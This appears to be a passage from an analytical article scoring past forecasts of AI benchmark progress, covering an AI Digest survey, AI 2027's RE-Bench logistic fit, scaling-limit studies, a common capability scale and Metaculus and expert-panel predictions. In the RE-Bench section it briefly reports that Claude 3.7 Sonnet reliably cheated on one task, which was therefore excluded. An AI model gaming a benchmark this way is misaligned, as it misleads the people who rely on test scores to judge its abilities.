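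The survey had 421 participants, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the other two benchmarks were also fairly good:

| Benchmark | Before o3 | After o3 | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
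| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The o3 column matters because OpenAI announced that model while the survey was open. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 participants answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The medians therefore combine forecasts made before and after the announcement, and the fair no-change forecast depends on which scores the tester starts from. On the four percentage benchmarks, the survey's skill is 0.67 relative to a no-change forecast based on the scores after o3, and 0.75 relative to one based on the scores before it.

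The OSWorld result also changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published its analysis. The correction doubled the survey's forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

The survey's forecasts were too low on the three percentage benchmarks that started at 35% or less, though only by 0.7 points on FrontierMath. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 71.7%, and their skill relative to a no-change forecast there was only 0.23. Some participants had forecast values near 90% on this benchmark, arguing that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. The S-curve may have been the right shape, but these participants may have misjudged where the benchmark was on it, because a logistic curve with a ceiling near 100% is already slowing at 72%.

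AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also forecast too high a score, and by a wider margin. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, report that it predicted a rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated how fast AI had progressed relative to the whole scenario, where 100% would mean exactly on schedule. They estimated about 65%, then revised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The result depends on the averaging method. Combining categories of predictions gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the first method.

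A forecaster's overall rank in the survey is a poor guide to how accurate their benchmark forecasts were, because the survey also asked about revenue, risk and public opinion. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she registered her predictions a week before o3 and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. Two members of the AI Futures Project who finished in the top 50 did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress.

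### AI 2027's forecast for RE-Bench

In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used a growth curve to forecast when AI models would saturate RE-Bench. They included five of its seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as scoring 1.5, roughly the average score they expected from the best human, at no more than the cost of a human. The best model at the time scored about 0.6.

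The forecast came from a logistic curve fitted to the record scores, with a floor of 0. The data couldn't pin down the ceiling, so Lifland and Jurkovic drew it from a normal distribution centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026.

That distribution puts the ceiling below 1.5 only 2.3% of the time, so the curve almost had to saturate. The mean of 2.0 is also hard to square with the estimate that Lifland and Jurkovic used to choose their threshold, an average ceiling of 1.67 across tasks. If the growth rate stays the same, going from 0.6 to 1.5 takes 42% longer with a ceiling of 1.67 than with one of 2.0:

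- Ceiling of 2.0: ln(1.5/0.5) - ln(0.6/1.4) = 1.95
- Ceiling of 1.67: ln(1.5/0.17) - ln(0.6/1.07) = 2.76

Refitting the rate would change this somewhat. Lifland and Jurkovic found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year, which they considered a small effect. A computational physicist who reviewed the model objected that they had tried only ceilings well above the threshold. With a ceiling of 1.4, the benchmark would never saturate. In December 2025, the forecasters added a note that their claim held only within the range they had tested.

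The physicist also fitted the logistic without fixing the ceiling. The curve implied that RE-Bench scores had already nearly stopped rising. He didn't believe this result and used it to show that the ceiling could not be determined from the data.

His other main criticism was that the fitted curve was not an input to the simulation behind AI 2027's timelines, which used each forecaster's own range for the saturation date. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these ranges. The physicist withdrew a separate claim that the write-up had omitted the ranges, but still thought the write-up gave the curve too large a role. The published page now includes a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

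By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 1.27, according to Google DeepMind. That was more than twice the score at which the unconstrained curve had nearly flattened, so assuming a ceiling worked much better than estimating one. The forecast date also looked plausible, because if scores kept following a logistic curve at their average pace since the end of 2024, they would pass 1.5 in early August 2026 with a ceiling of 2.0, or in late October with a ceiling of 1.67.

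Those dates are rough because the scores come from different setups. Google DeepMind obtained the 1.27 in Deep Think mode, which uses extra computation on each problem, so the condition about cost could also matter. The choice of five tasks matters too, because the maximum possible score differs by task. The maximums listed in the survey average 1.82 across all seven tasks, but the average for five ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two a tester drops. At the low end, a score of 1.5 would require near-perfect results.

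Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that a model would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench in 2027. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that this date was probably too late because of the study's data. They were right, since a model reached that score in November 2025.

The estimated ceiling for GPQA Diamond was also too low. Krakauer put it at 92% in a paper that appeared in April 2026, but Google DeepMind had already reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

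### Saturating curves tested on later models

The "Prescriptive Scaling" study by Zhang and colleagues uses data from thousands of open-weight models, far more than any of these forecasts. Its sigmoids use training computation instead of time to set a limit that 98% of models should stay below.

The first of the study's four periods ends in June 2024, and each of the others lasts three months. The researchers tested the curves from each of the first three periods on the period that followed. They compared the sigmoid with three alternatives: a single limit for all models, a separate limit for each band of computation, and a more flexible rising curve called an I-spline.

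Each method's score is its pinball loss, which suits forecasts of a high percentile. A model one point above the predicted limit gives a loss of 0.98, while a model one point below it gives a loss of only 0.02. The loss is therefore lowest when about 2% of models exceed the limit. The table gives the average results for later models over the three tests and six benchmarks.

| Method | Pinball loss × 1,000 | Average coverage error |
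|---|---|---|
| Single limit | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Limit for each band | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

The sigmoid's skill against the single limit is 0.21, so knowing the amount of computation clearly helped. Its skill against the separate limits is only 0.01, so the S-shape itself added very little. The I-spline was no better than the sigmoid despite its extra flexibility, which is a good reason to choose the simpler curve.

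A coverage error of 2.2 points is large for a 98% limit. If coverage is too low by that much, 4.2% of models exceed the limit instead of 2%, more than twice as many as expected. A limit set too high can never produce an error larger than 2 points, because coverage can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues report that errors on four of the six benchmarks stayed within 2 points, but this tests only whether the limits were too low.

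The forecasts failed most on MATH Level 5, where too many later models beat the limit. The researchers attribute this to better methods, which let models score higher with the same amount of computation. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated 98% limit on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

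Part of that rise may reflect more training computation, because developers can train a small model for longer. When models with equal training computation are compared, the limit on MATH Level 5 rose mainly among those trained with the most computation.

Each of the three main tests looks only about a quarter ahead. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated 2,400 models that weren't on the leaderboard, some of them released up to a year after it closed in March 2025. The old limits still held on most benchmarks, though MATH Level 5 was again the main exception. This is stronger evidence that the curves remain accurate over time, but it doesn't show when scores will saturate. To predict that, a forecaster would also have to estimate how much computation developers will use and how far better methods will move the curve. On mathematics, better methods mattered more than computation.

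### Forecasting from a common capability scale

Ho and colleagues' "Rosetta Stone" places models and benchmarks on one scale instead of fitting a separate growth curve to each benchmark. It extends the frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67) in a straight line. GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the forecast for October 2028 is about 4.4. That increase is roughly three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

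They don't publish saturation dates, but they point out that the same method can forecast individual benchmarks. Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 3. A score of 90% requires a capability of

3.0 + ln(0.9/0.1) / 3 = 3.73

The frontier was 1.08 units short of that level when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. At 0.55 units a year, it would reach it in late July 2027. The range for the rate gives dates from March 2027 to January 2028.

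This range is too narrow because it treats the benchmark's difficulty as known. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models still score close to zero. If the true difficulty is 2.7, saturation comes six and a half months earlier. The common scale makes it possible to forecast a benchmark with almost no past scores, but the forecast still requires information about the benchmark's difficulty.

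The paper reports one backtest, in which a straight line extended from September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the next year. The researchers chose that date, just before the first reasoning models, as the hardest case. The small error is encouraging, but the test covers only one starting date. The paper also doesn't describe recalculating the capability scale using only the results available in 2024, so later data may have influenced the starting trend.

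A small error in forecast capability can produce a large error in the forecast score. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the whole history and found that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who assumed the earlier rate would underestimate capability by 0.34 units after one year at the later rate. On the invented benchmark, that is the difference between scoring 50% and 73%.

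Their other checks don't test forecasts. The capability scale predicted METR's time horizons well for models left out of the fit, but the researchers chose those models at random instead of holding out the newest ones.

A single scale also works only while models improve at most tasks together. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had four models, so the drop may be noise. If it is real, a method based on a common factor will become less reliable for specialised benchmarks.

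Epoch AI's capabilities index uses a rescaled version of the same method, so it gives an early check on the trend. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scores 157, and the best model since then scores 173. That is a rise of 16 points in less than a year, compared with the earlier trend of 14 points a year, so a straight-line forecast would again have been slightly too low.

### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

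Most of these forecasts give a score for a fixed date. A few others name a threshold and say when models will reach it.

Fifteen people answered a September 2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). Their median estimate was 7 January 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was still 80.9%, so the estimate was too early. This is weak evidence against the forecasters, because half of all outcomes should come later than a well-calibrated median. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range of October 2025 to September 2027. The best score in Google DeepMind's table from February was 80.8%, which was still consistent with that range.

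Forty Metaculus forecasters gave 8 December 2027 as the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, with a range from April 2027 to February 2029. That date is much later than Lifland and Jurkovic's logistic curve suggested. Progress up to February 2026 was more consistent with the curve, because even the slower of the two extrapolations above passes 1.5 six months before the Metaculus range begins.

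*AI and Its Consequences* gave an 85% probability that a frontier system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The Brier score is (1 - 0.85)² = 0.02 if that happened and 0.85² = 0.72 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

The answer may depend on which evaluator's score is used. The best result in Epoch AI's own runs is 83%, on a results page that dates from June 2026 or later. Developers tend to report higher scores, by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI also hasn't run every model on the benchmark (it has no score for GPT-5.2, for example), so its 83% can't settle a question that covers all frontier systems. Forecasts would be easier to judge if the question named the evaluator and the setup.

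Expert panels' forecasts have more often been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The institute had found similar underestimates in earlier forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores.

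In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the 2026 panel's median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon in METR's data by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. METR published a figure of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 was closer. She expected the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index to reach 169 by the end of the year, and it has already reached 173. Part of the 4-point difference may come from revisions to the index since January, so comparing the predicted gain with the actual gain would be a fairer test.
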